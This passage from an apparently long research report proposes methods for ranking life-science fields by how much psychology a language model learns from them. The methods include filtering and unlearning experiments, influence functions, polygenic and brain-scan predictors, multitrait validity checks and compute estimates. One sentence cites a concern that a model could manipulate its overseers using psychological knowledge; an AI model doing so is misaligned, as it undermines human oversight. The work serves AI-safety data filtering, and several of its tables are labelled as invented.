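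The same thing could happen with psychology. Transcripts of laboratory experiments have a distinctive format, and a model could reduce its loss quickly just by learning that participants answer with single letters. Fine-tuning every model on some experiments and testing it on others, the earlier remedy for floor effects, would help here too.

Glarou and Jaggi also made relearning harder by occasionally training the model, during pretraining, to get worse at predicting medical documents. The model with 1,030 million parameters then needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone, though still only 0.01 per cent of its pretraining data. A developer might use this method as an extra safeguard, but it would be unsuitable for measuring how much a field reveals, because it deliberately damages what the model would have learned from the rest of the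 corpus.

### The experiment for the life sciences

A researcher could combine these methods to rank the life sciences. The base corpus would be the other science that the developer plans to use, such as physics, chemistry and mathematics. The field corpora would come from the six life sciences in the intuitive order. Every model would train on the same number of tokens, with neutral text replacing any missing field. The researcher would score each model on held-out human responses and matched control items, as described earlier.

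The simplest design adds one field at a time to the base corpus. An alternative starts with all six fields and removes one at a time. The two designs can produce different results when fields overlap. In the invented example below, a model trained on the base corpus has a surprise of 0.950 bits on human choices. Adding neuroscience alone lowers it to 0.925, psychiatry alone to 0.890, and both to 0.880.

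| Field | Gain when added first | Gain when added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.0175 |
| Psychiatry | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.0525 |

Neuroscience appears to reveal much less when psychiatry is already present, because the two fields contain some of the same information. A developer who has already decided to exclude psychiatry should use the first column. Someone who wants a single score for each field could use its Shapley value, which is the field's average gain over every order in which the fields might be added. These values add up to the total gain of 0.070 bits. Six fields make 64 possible corpora, so calculating the values takes 64 training runs, or 192 if each is run three times. Adding and removing single fields takes only 14 runs without repeats.

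Repeated runs are necessary because two models trained on the same data end up slightly different. Suppose that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.005 bits and the real difference between immunology and infectious disease is 0.004 bits. It would take about 13 runs for each field to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.002 bits, half the real difference. The ends of the ranking would be clear after a few runs, but settling the middle could take a great many. The studies above used few repeats. Shilov and colleagues averaged three runs, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once.

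Bits per response are hard to picture, and another method from *Beyond Data Filtering* would help. Shilov and colleagues trained a series of models on English stories with increasing amounts of Spanish and plotted each model's Spanish loss. They could then convert any other model's Spanish loss into the number of Spanish tokens that would ordinarily produce it. One of their models confined most of its Spanish to parameters that they later deleted. After the deletion, the model retained as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled tokens as a model would ordinarily learn from 965,000.

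A researcher could draw the same curve for psychology by adding 1, 10 and 100 million tokens of psychology papers to the base corpus. If 500 million tokens of immunology lowered the loss on human responses as much as 2 million tokens of psychology papers did, the immunology text would be equivalent to 0.4 per cent of its length in psychology papers. A developer could understand and compare such percentages more easily than differences in bits.

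Corpus support, τ, would add a measure of how much each field prepares a model to learn about people. The researcher would train one model on the science corpus plus a large set of human responses, and another on the science corpus alone. τ is the second model's odds on the right answer divided by the first model's. Suppose a test asks where a character will look among 20 places, and the models give the right answer probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30 at the same background loss. The odds are 9 and 0.43, so τ is 0.048. If removing psychiatry from the corpus lowers the second probability to 0.20 and leaves the first unchanged, τ falls to 0.028, and psychiatry accounts for 42 per cent of the corpus support. If removing plant genetics lowers the second probability only to 0.295, plant genetics accounts for about 2.4 per cent.

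Tests with many options are better for measuring small amounts of corpus support, because guessing produces less apparent support. On a question with two options, a model that knows nothing about people still gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1. A fully trained model at 0.90 has odds of 9, so the guessing model would appear to have a corpus support of 1/9, or about 0.11. With 20 options, guessing gives about 0.006.

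Finally, the researcher would give each model a limited supply of human responses and measure its acquisition cost. The control would be the same responses with the answers swapped, as if from people who consistently prefer the options that real people avoid. These imaginary people are just as predictable as real ones, so a model that has learned something true about people from its science corpus should learn the real responses faster. The ratio of the two acquisition costs would show how much that knowledge helped. The researcher should use several kinds of response, because learning one kind may not help with another. One chess model trained on replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked, did not get better at replying to checks where blocking was the only legal move.

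Model size may be the greatest practical obstacle. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak for medical exams to show any effect of filtering, and the false-belief tests described earlier needed models with billions of parameters. Glarou and Jaggi used a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, by which a model with a billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens. A field with 100,000 papers of 6,000 tokens each would make up 3 per cent of that. This share is probably large enough for a detectable effect, since the Rust documents in the experiment above made up only 0.22 per cent of the text.

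Using small models might reduce the cost. Marosi and Antal measured how withholding examples delayed several skills in models with between 60 million and a billion parameters, then predicted the delays in models with 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.058 nats. If the effect of removing a field were also stable across model sizes, a researcher could run most of the experiment on small models and confirm it with a few large ones. But this would only work for psychological skills that small models show some sign of.

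Shilov and colleagues save compute in a different way. Their method assigns a small set of parameters to a subject and lets documents on that subject update only those parameters, so that deleting them after training removes most of the subject. A researcher might give each field its own set, train once, and delete one set at a time. On Wikipedia, the method needed only 5 or 6 per cent more compute. However, what the model learns from unlabelled text on the same subject also tends to end up in the assigned parameters. This is useful for filtering out a subject, but it could distort a comparison between fields. Psychiatry's parameters could also absorb psychology from neuroscience papers, which would overstate how much psychiatry reveals and understate how much neuroscience does.

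### Influence functions as a cheaper substitute

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training document counted for slightly more, without training the model again. They are one form of data attribution, the study of which training data led to a given behaviour. The estimate uses gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would change a loss. For a document z and a set of psychology items:

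influence of z = − (gradient of psychology loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

H describes how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. A negative result means that giving z more weight would lower the psychology loss, so the model can learn something useful about people from z. Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it. In principle, someone could train one model on all six fields, score every paper, and add up the scores for each field, instead of training 64 models.

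In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper without new experiments, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) favour using attribution to choose training data, but point out that the scores for individual documents do not add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Suppose that 10,000 immunology papers all mention that patients tend to stop treatment once they feel better. Removing any one of them would change nothing, so each would have an influence close to zero, even though removing all of them would remove that information. Adding up the scores could therefore make a repetitive field appear harmless.

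The scores also depend on when the researcher computes them. A document that helps early in training may contribute little once the model has learned its content, while another becomes useful only after the model has learned enough to understand it. Influence scores computed at the end of training could therefore be low for a field from which the model learned the basics. Like held-out tests, attribution has a floor effect. If the model scores near chance on the psychology items, there is little behaviour for attribution to explain.

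Matlin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2025 study of toxic language by Coalson and colleagues, who trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and used influence functions to find the documents most responsible for its toxic output. Removing the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing the top half reduced it by 33 per cent, but raised a standard measure of the model's error on ordinary text by 21 per cent. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common words and a few unusual tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and instead reduced the effect of about 2 per cent of tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of between four and ten.

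Psychology items could mislead in the same way. Stories about beliefs are full of words such as "she" and "thinks", and influence functions might give high scores to any paper that uses them. Subtracting the control items' scores should remove some of this effect, but it would not help with psychological information spread thinly across many documents, such as that in the drug trial tables described earlier.

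Attribution methods can also disagree with each other. Matlin and colleagues warn that current estimates are sensitive to the choice of test question and rely on approximations that can fail for large networks. Methods of finding useful data that take less compute may not agree with these estimates. In the studies they cite, choosing web text by its similarity to a reference collection did no better than choosing at random, and ratings of text quality often didn't match how much the text helped a model. Nobody appears to have tested whether two influence methods would rank the life sciences in the same order. Matlin and colleagues recommend comparing the estimates with the results of retraining small models, which would show whether a surprising result came from the data or from the approximation.

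Their own earlier work came closer to psychology, using targeted unlearning to compare the data that supports a model's performance on social tests with the data that supports its performance on technical ones. They caution that unlearning is an imperfect substitute for removing data, because it can damage related knowledge and because Deeb and Roger found, in the later version of their paper, that suppressed behaviour can return after training on independent facts. The proposal to erase psychology from a trained model and see which sciences it gets worse at has the same weaknesses.

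Influence functions would probably be most useful for choosing which training runs to do. If they attributed most of neuroscience's influence on psychology items to papers about decision-making, a researcher could train one model without those papers and another without an equal number of randomly chosen neuroscience papers. If the first model predicted people much worse than the second, it would make sense to split neuroscience into two corpora and score them separately.

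## Datasets that are not text: genomes, brain scans and measurements

Much life-science data consists of DNA sequences, images and tables of measurements. A word classifier doesn't work on a genome, and a model trained only on brain scans cannot read a story about a false belief. A researcher can instead measure how well the data predict a psychological trait, which requires the data and a trait score from the same people. The researcher trains the best available predictor on most of these people and reports its R², the share of variation in the trait that it explains, for the rest.

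Noise in the trait scores limits even a perfect predictor, as with the noise ceiling on held-out tasks. If the scores have a reliability of 0.90, meaning that people's results on two sittings of the same test correlate at 0.90, no predictor can be expected to explain more than 90 per cent of the variation in the scores.

Heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences, limits how much genomes can reveal about that trait. *Effect of polygenic scores on the relationship between psychosis and cognition* gives heritabilities of 60 to 80 per cent for schizophrenia, 60 to 85 per cent for bipolar disorder and 50 per cent for intelligence. But most large genetic studies cover only common DNA variants, which account for about 20 per cent of the variation in each of these traits.

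### Predicting schooling from DNA

The usual predictor is a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of a great many variants. Researchers first run a genome-wide association study. For each of millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, they estimate how much the trait changes with each copy of a variant. A person's score is then:

score = Σ (estimated effect of a variant) × (copies the person carries: 0, 1 or 2)

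Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, studied the years of schooling of about 3 million people and found 3,952 genetic variants with a statistically reliable link to it. Each copy of a typical variant was associated with only 1.4 more weeks of schooling. The researchers then used their estimated effects to build a genetic score, and tested it on two groups of Americans whose data they had left out of the estimates. Beyond what sex, birth year and ancestry explained, the score explained 15.8 per cent of the variation in schooling in the younger group and 12.0 per cent in the older, or 13.3 per cent on average. By the usual conversion, 13.3 per cent is 0.10 bits per person.

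The score separates groups much better than it separates individuals. In the younger group, 7 per cent of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71 per cent in the highest tenth. But with an R² of 0.133, knowing one person's score narrows the spread of their likely schooling by only about 7 per cent, and Okbay and colleagues conclude that the score cannot meaningfully predict an individual's schooling.

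### Comparing siblings

Part of the score's accuracy comes from family background. Parents who pass on variants associated with schooling may also have more education and money, and a score can pick up differences between regions or social groups. Siblings share the same family background, region and social group, and chance determines which of their parents' variants each one inherits.

Okbay and colleagues used this natural experiment by controlling for the parents' scores in about 53,000 people with genetic data on a sibling and 3,500 with data on both parents. The link between score and schooling shrank to 0.556 of its original size. R² depends on the square of this link, so only 31 per cent of the R² remained. The same reduction would lower the average R² from 13.3 per cent to about 4 per cent, or 0.03 bits. For cognitive tests 68 per cent of the R² remained, and for height 83 per cent.

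Other studies also find that schooling and school grades are sensitive to family background, but their results for cognitive ability differ. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found that predictions were 48 per cent weaker for IQ and 49 per cent weaker for school grades within families than between them. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) quotes a newer study of 5,378 sibling pairs in which the association with cognitive ability fell by only about 12 per cent.

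*Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) combined family data from 16 groups of mostly European ancestry. Controlling for parents' DNA halved the share of variation in schooling that common genetic variants could explain, from about 14 to 7 per cent, but the share for cognitive performance stayed at about 19 per cent. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) had reported a fall from 24 to 14 per cent for cognitive ability, which Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues could not reproduce.

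A developer who wants to know what a system could guess about someone from their genome should use the larger figure, from unrelated people, because a guess that works through family background is still a guess about that person. For the same reason, heritability sets a firm limit on the accuracy of these guesses only within families. Among unrelated people, the score for schooling explained 13.3 per cent of the variation, nearly twice the 7 per cent that Tan and colleagues attribute to the direct effects of common variants.

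The larger figure also does not hold for all populations. Okbay and colleagues built their score from people of European ancestry, and in two samples of Americans of African ancestry it explained only 1.3 and 2.3 per cent of the variation in schooling. A dataset's value therefore depends on whose genomes it contains and whose traits the system is meant to predict.

### Psychiatric traits

Psychiatric scores explain less. *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics* reports that they predict about 8 per cent of the variation in liability to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, 6 per cent for major depression, 5 per cent for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and 2 per cent for autism. Liability is an assumed underlying risk that varies smoothly between people, whether or not they ever become ill. The scores are more informative at the extremes, where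 people in the top 1 per cent of schizophrenia scores are nearly 40 times as likely to have a diagnosis as those in the bottom 1 per cent.

Polygenic scores explain less in other settings. Among about 77,000 Chinese adults, *Phenome-Wide Associations of Polygenic Scores for Schizophrenia and Major Depression* found that the best scores explained 3.07 per cent of the liability to schizophrenia and 0.71 per cent of the liability to depression. *A common neural signature between genetic and environmental risk for mental illness* studied 6,535 young Americans and found that scores for four disorders each explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the matching symptoms.

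*Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues, 2026) studied Norwegian children and both their parents. Accounting for the parents' genetic scores for depression reduced the link between a child's own score and the child's symptoms by a factor of 2.3. Only the mother's score explained the reduction. Mothers also filled in the questionnaire about their children's symptoms, so their own mood may have influenced the answers, although the study does not test this.

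These traits are also quite different from what people think, want or approve of. The closest to an interest is the subject someone chooses to study. *Genetic associations with educational fields* tested scores for ten subject areas on 36,501 people. The best-performing score, for arts and humanities, had a value of about 0.005 on a measure similar to R².

### Predicting traits from brain scans

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, tested how closely brain scans relate to psychological measures, using three large datasets covering about 50,000 people. Their main analysis used 3,928 American children aged nine and ten who had kept still enough in the scanner. They measured the thickness of the brain's outer layer and resting-state connectivity, which is how closely activity in different regions rises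 and falls together while a person lies still. They then correlated each brain measure with each of 41 other measures, mostly from cognitive tests and mental health questionnaires.

The median absolute value of about 11 million correlations was 0.01, and only the top 1 per cent exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in the other half of the sample was 0.16, an R² of under 3 per cent. Earlier studies often reported correlations above 0.2, but they typically had about 25 participants. With so few participants, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction.

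Combining many brain measures in one predictor worked better. The best result was a correlation of 0.39 between connectivity and crystallised intelligence, which covers acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. That is an R² of 0.15, or 0.12 bits per person. On average, combined predictors reached a correlation of only 0.17 on new people, compared with 0.46 on the people they were trained on. Cognitive tests were easier to predict than mental health.

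The scans' own reliability limits these results. For a single brain measure and a single test:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scan × reliability of test)

The cognitive test had a reliability of 0.90 and the children's connectivity scans had a reliability of 0.48, so a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.33. Connectivity reliability was 0.79 in the collection with an hour of scanning per person and 0.39 in the one with six minutes. Differences in scanning time could therefore give two datasets of the same kind very different scores. Marek and colleagues expected better scans to raise the correlations only slightly.

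Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that much of the apparent inflation came from testing predictors on the same people used to train them. The inflation disappeared with standard cross-validation, which tests each predictor on people whose data were not used to train it. With a different prediction method, they also found that 75 to 500 participants were enough for reliable results on five of six measures, one of which was age. These findings affect estimates of the sample size a study needs more than estimates of how much scans reveal. The average correlation in their connectivity data was about 0.2, which explains 4 per cent of the variation.

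Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that better study designs make findings more repeatable. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* describes difficulty repeating reported links between personality and brain networks, but does not conclude that no such links exist.

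### A particular person and people in general

An R² from a genome or brain scan measures how much the data reveal about the person who supplied them, whereas psychology gain measures how much better a model predicts people after training on the data. A dataset can score high on one measure and zero on the other.

Some genetic variants are associated with slightly more schooling, but a dataset containing only a million genomes does not record this. The data would look almost the same if each of those variants were associated with slightly less schooling. A model trained on the genomes could learn which variants tend to occur together and which populations they are common in, but not how any of them relates to schooling.

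The file would look slightly different because people do not choose partners at random. Okbay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.175 between partners' schooling scores, whereas choosing partners with similar amounts of schooling would produce only about 0.03. When people with similar variants have children together, variants on different chromosomes become slightly correlated in the population. Unlabelled genomes therefore contain faint evidence of who has children with whom. A model seems unlikely to recognise what this evidence shows, because differences in ancestry leave similar patterns.

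Labels change what a model can learn, but perhaps less than they seem to. A model trained on genomes paired with school records would learn the effects of genetic variants, which would help it predict only people whose genomes it could see. A model trained on psychiatric interviews could apply what it learned to any overseer, and the manipulation that worries Kumar and Garrabrant needs no biological data about the overseer.

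The table applies this distinction to several kinds of data. The entries are judgements.

| Data | About the person measured | About people in general |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes alone | Schooling and risk of illness, weakly, if the system knows the published effects of variants | Faint traces of how people choose partners |
| Genomes with school records | Schooling, weakly | How much schooling people get, from the records |
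| Resting brain scans alone | Very little without labels | How brains are organised |
| Scans with tasks and answers | What the person is experiencing, in some cases | How people respond to the tasks, from the answers |

Genomes would reveal something about individuals to a system that had also read a genetics database listing the effects of variants, so two datasets that seem harmless separately could be informative together.

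Brain scans from a small experiment on pain could contain more general information about people than scans of 30,000 people at rest, because people's brains respond to some events in similar ways. Spisak and colleagues cite models that were trained on as few as 20 participants to predict changing mental states, such as pain, and still worked well on more than 600 people from 20 other studies. Marek and colleagues also found that averaging about 25 people's scans gives an accurate picture of how the human brain is organised.

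Much of that information may be in the labels rather than the scans. Someone could test this by training three models, the first on the base corpus alone, the second on the corpus plus the record of tasks and answers, and the third on the corpus, the record and the scans. Suppose their average surprise on held-out human choices was 0.950, 0.930 and 0.929 bits, respectively. Nearly all the gain would come from the record, so a developer could keep the scans and remove the answers.

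### Probing a genome or protein model

A cheaper experiment would probe an existing genome language model, which has learned to predict hidden or missing letters of DNA. The researcher would run several thousand people's genomes through the model and fit a linear probe to predict a trait such as schooling.

A score near zero would mean very little, because the number of labelled people limits what anyone can find. Okbay and colleagues made this easy to see by using uniform methods to rebuild the scores from earlier studies of schooling.

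| People in the study | Variation in schooling explained |
|---|---|
| 126,559 | 2.6% |
| 293,723 | 5.8% |
| 405,072 | 6.9% |
| 1,131,881 | 10.1% |
| 3,037,499 | 13.3% |

The genomes contained the same information throughout, but the researchers could use more of it when they had more labels. A probe trained on 5,000 people would probably find almost nothing, unless the genome model had already learned something that let the probe learn from fewer labels.

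A score above zero would be just as hard to interpret. A model's activations probably represent ancestry, and a probe could predict schooling from ancestry because the two are correlated in many countries. The researcher should control for ancestry and test the probe on siblings. They should also run the same probe directly on counts of each person's variants. Only a higher score on the activations than on the counts would be evidence that the model had learned something useful.

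Even that improvement would probably reflect biology. A genome model might learn which changes are likely to damage a gene, and that would help a probe pick out variants that affect the brain. The model would need fewer labelled people than a simple score does, but it would contain no more information than before about why anyone leaves school. Protein models are even further from psychology. Most proteins differ little from one person to the next, so a typical probe would ask about genes, for example whether a protein has a known link to schizophrenia.

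Recent genome models were built for other purposes, so they do not settle how much genomes reveal about human psychology. *Multi-megabase scale genome interpretation with genetic language models* (2025) used genomes from UK Biobank, a large British health study, together with records of participants' traits and illnesses, so its model had labels to learn from. Niu (2025), in *Incorporating LLM Embeddings for Variation Across the Human Genome*, describes a system that writes a short text about each of 8.9 billion possible variants and uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers for predicting genetic risk. The texts draw partly on the GWAS Catalog, a database of published links between variants and traits, so good predictions of a psychological trait from these lists could simply repeat earlier findings.

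*GenoBERT* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a better candidate for probing, a model that fills in missing parts of people's genotypes. That task needs no information about traits. If a probe on such a model predicted a trait better than plain variant counts did with the same number of labelled people, and still did so among siblings, the model would have learned something relevant to the trait from unlabelled genomes.

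For most datasets, checking what accompanies the measurements would probably be more productive. Files of scans and genomes often come with column headings, diagnoses, questionnaire answers and notes, which are text or can easily be converted to it. A classifier can flag a column named "depression score", and a researcher can measure the psychology gain from the column's contents.

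## From separate measures to a ranking of life-science fields

Applying all of these methods to the life sciences would give each field several scores, such as a share of psychology headings, a psychology gain and a probe's R². The scores have different units and may rank the fields differently. Psychologists faced a similar problem in measuring traits such as honesty, and they have a standard way to check whether several measures capture one property.

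### Agreement between methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score mixes the property of interest with the effects of the method. They cited a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the association test's score for courtesy. The ratings probably reflected how much the children liked a classmate more than how courteous the classmate was.

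Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring one property agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other properties. In 1936, a test of social intelligence failed on discriminant validity because its parts correlated about as well with a test of general mental alertness as with one another. The control items matter because a psychology gain that only reflected general skill would fail in the same way.

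To apply the idea to scientific fields, a researcher needs a second property that people could easily confuse with psychology, such as how much a field teaches about human bodies. The researcher then scores each field on the two properties, using both subject headings and training runs. The correlations below, across 24 fields, are invented.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Psychology by headings, psychology by training | 0.65 |
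| Bodies by headings, bodies by training | 0.70 |
| Psychology by headings, bodies by headings | 0.50 |
| Psychology by training, bodies by training | 0.45 |
| Psychology by headings, bodies by training | 0.30 |
| Psychology by training, bodies by headings | 0.35 |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. First, the two measures of psychology should correlate well above zero, and they do, at 0.65. Second, that correlation should exceed those between different properties measured by different methods (0.30 and 0.35), and third, it should exceed those between different properties measured by the same method (0.50 and 0.45). It meets both conditions. Fourth, the properties should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses, which takes at least three properties to check. If the two measures of psychology had correlated at only 0.40, the headings would have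 been better at picking out papers about humans in general than papers about psychology.

The methods must also be independent of each other. Campbell and Fiske considered two clearly distinct methods a satisfactory minimum. A classifier trained on PubMed's subject labels would agree with a count of those labels for reasons unrelated to psychology. Probes and held-out tasks both depend on the same trained model, so an unusual training run would affect both. A text-based measure and a training-based one are therefore the best pair.

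Research on interdisciplinarity shows that different measures can rank fields very differently even when they share data. Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, ranked 224 fields by how much they draw on other disciplines, using 23 measures, some of them variants of one another. Nanoscience came 3rd on one measure and 209th on another, though all the measures relied on journal categories and citations.

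When methods disagree, one or both may be inadequate, or the property may not be a single thing. Psychological knowledge could easily be several things, as the four kinds described earlier suggest, and each might then need its own ranking. Statisticians have since built more elaborate models for separating properties from methods, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these models often fail to reach a solution and that experts don't agree on how to specify them. With two dozen fields, it seems better to read the table directly.

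### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It takes every pair of fields, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The ranks below are invented and run from the least psychological field to the most.

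| Field | Rank by headings | Rank by training |
|---|---|---|
| Plant genetics | 1 | 1 |
| Infectious disease | 2 | 4 |
| Immunology | 3 | 2 |
| Neuroscience | 4 | 3 |
| Psychiatry | 5 | 5 |

Five fields make ten pairs. The rankings order two of those pairs differently, infectious disease with immunology and infectious disease with neuroscience, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

That is weaker evidence than it looks. Five fields can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of these disagree with a given ranking on two pairs or fewer, so a random ranking would do this well about 12 per cent of the time. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*, five items need a tau of 0.8 to reach even the 10 per cent significance level, while for ten items a tau of 0.6 reaches the 1 per cent level. StatsDirect's *Kendall's Tau Distribution*, a help page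 for statistical software, applies the same counting to a tutor's two rankings of ten students, which had a tau of 0.51. About 2.3 per cent of the 3.6 million possible orders would match as well or better.

Adding easy cases makes agreement look stronger. Suppose the researcher adds pure mathematics and clinical psychology, and both methods put them at opposite ends of the ranking. There are now 21 pairs and still two disagreements, so tau rises to 0.81, and the probability of agreement at least this strong arising by chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. But the added fields provide no new information about infectious disease, so the researcher should also report tau for the disputed middle fields alone.

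Two rankings can disagree on many pairs even when their tau is too high to be plausibly due to chance. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models on 25 general-purpose corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, to test whether small models could identify which corpora would produce the best large ones. Models with 150 million parameters put about 80 per cent of pairs of corpora in the same order as models with a billion. This is again a tau of about 0.6, but with 25 corpora, unrelated rankings would almost never give a tau that high. The two rankings still disagree on about 60 of the 300 pairs.

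### A protocol

The researcher should write down the fields, tests and scoring methods before seeing any results. *Science and its significant other* (2017) describes how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s tried to arrange the sciences from "hard" to "soft" by looking for variables that matched their intuitions. Storer, for example, tested two measures and showed that they fitted his own idea of the hierarchy. A researcher who adjusted the tests until psychiatry came top would also only be confirming the intuitive order.

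The next step is to define the fields, each of which could be a set of journals, a set of subject headings or a cluster of similar abstracts. Wang and Schneider call the journal categories in the database they used arbitrary in their details, and note that one common scheme has about 40 categories and another 250. *Universality of scholarly impact metrics* (2013) compared measures of researchers' impact under journal categories, users' own labels and hand-made clusters, and the measures kept the same order with a few exceptions. The ranking of scientific fields may be less stable. The researcher could compute the text-based scores under all three definitions, and train extra models only where the results differ. Splitting the six life sciences into about 24 narrower fields would also make tau more informative.

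The field corpora should then be as alike as possible in everything except subject. The researcher would draw the same amount of text from each field, perhaps 600 million tokens, remove duplicates and reference lists in the same way, and avoid comparing full papers from one field with abstracts from another. Badly scanned text would make a field look less informative than it is.

The base corpus, again the rest of the developer's planned science, should stay the same throughout. A pilot run would show whether models trained on it can score above chance on the tests. Rathi and Radford found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on biomedical tests after training on an ordinary web collection, so they switched to an educational one with more biomedical text. Models trained on a base of mathematics and physics could do poorly on psychology tests for the same reason.

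The researcher would train models of 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on the base corpus plus each field, and on the base plus neutral text. Each combination needs at least three runs, with different starting weights and, where the field is large enough, different samples of its papers.

Every model then takes the held-out psychology tests and the matched control items. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability small models gave to the correct answer predicted the ranking of large models at least as well as the small models' accuracy did. Measuring this probability also made it possible to use two programming tests that had been too hard for the small models. But they suggest that a model may give every option in a question a higher probability just because its training data covered the subject. A field could therefore seem to teach psychology when it only taught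 the vocabulary, so the researcher should also report the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong ones.

The pilot can help researchers choose between tests. In *DataDecide*, tests predicted the final order well when scores were similar across repeated runs or very different across corpora. Researchers can calculate both kinds of variation without looking at which field ranks first.

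To estimate the ranking's uncertainty, the researcher randomly resamples the test experiments and the training runs, allowing repeats and keeping the original number of each, then recalculates the ranking. The researcher should resample whole experiments, because responses within one experiment tend to rise and fall together. If immunology ranks above infectious disease in 960 of 1,000 resamples, the order is fairly secure, but if it does so in only 710, the two fields are treated as tied.

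A field can tie with two others that do not tie with each other. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.005 bits, as in the earlier example, and each field has three runs, the standard error of the difference between two fields is about 0.004 bits. Gaps below two standard errors, or 0.008 bits, count as ties. The gains below are invented.

| Field | Gain (bits) | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
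| Plant genetics | 0.001 | 1 |
| Infectious disease | 0.010 | 2–3 |
| Immunology | 0.016 | 2–4 |
| Neuroscience | 0.022 | 3–4 |
| Psychiatry | 0.060 | 5 |

Immunology ties with both neuroscience and infectious disease, but neuroscience ranks clearly above infectious disease. Giving each field a range of ranks shows this pattern, which a single list would hide.

### The cost

*DataDecide* is also the best guide to how much computing the ranking would take. Its training runs took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. They included 75 full runs at a billion parameters, three for each of the 25 corpora. A study of 24 fields and one neutral comparison would also need 75 full runs.

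Magnusson and colleagues used 100 training tokens per parameter. Using 20, as Glarou and Jaggi did, would cut the computation for each run to about a fifth, so the 75 runs would take at most 164,000 hours. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model half the size needs a quarter of the computation, so adding the two smaller sizes would raise the total to about 215,000 hours. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that would cost about $430,000. The true cost is probably well below this, because the calculation assigns all 820,000 hours to the largest models, although the smaller ones used some of them.

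False-belief stories may need much larger models. Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 49 times as much computing as training one with a billion, so one for each of the 25 corpora could take up to 2.7 million hours. Each field's 600 million tokens would also make up only 0.4 per cent of the training text instead of 3 per cent, so their effect would be harder to see. An AI company or a well-funded institute could afford a ranking based on predicting choices, but might not be able to afford one based on inferring beliefs.

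### Choices that can reverse the order

Suppose a model learns 10 units of psychology from 1 billion words of field A and 6 units from 100 million words of field B. Field A has the larger total, but field B has six times the density (units per word). A developer who plans to include every available paper should worry more about A, while one who has room for only 100 million words from either field should worry more about B.

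Dividing the total by the number of words can mislead, because papers repeat one another. If the first 100 million words of field A provided 7 of its 10 units, A would reveal more than B even at equal size. The protocol's equal samples would detect this but would not show how much more the full text of A reveals. The researcher should train on two or three amounts of text from each field and publish the curve of units against words.

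Fields with the same average can also differ in how concentrated their psychology is. Suppose two fields each have 1,000 papers containing 100 units of psychology in total. In the first, ten papers contain 10 units each and the rest contain none, while in the second, every paper contains 0.1 units. Removing ten papers could eliminate all the psychology in the first field but only 1 per cent of it in the second. Concentrated psychology is therefore easier to remove, but more dangerous if a filter misses it, because models can learn a skill from a small amount of text. The published ranking should include the share of each field's score that comes from its most psychological 1 per cent of papers.

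Averaging over papers and pooling a field's contents can also rank fields differently. Wang and Schneider calculated one index of diversity both ways for 224 fields. The two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.91, but an individual field's position could still change greatly. Mathematics came 221st when they averaged the papers and 79th when they pooled all the references, presumably because each mathematics paper cites a narrow range of subjects but different papers cite different ones.

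Model size is the hardest of these choices to settle with little compute. In *DataDecide*, the performance trends of different corpora often crossed as models grew, although Magnusson and colleagues had difficulty telling true crossings from noise. Eight methods of extrapolating from several small sizes predicted the order no better than ranking the corpora at one size. Results on Social IQA, the test closest to psychology, were hard to predict at every scale. If two fields change places between 500 million and 1 billion parameters, the researcher should report them as tied and say that larger models might separate them.

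### Two fields at the border

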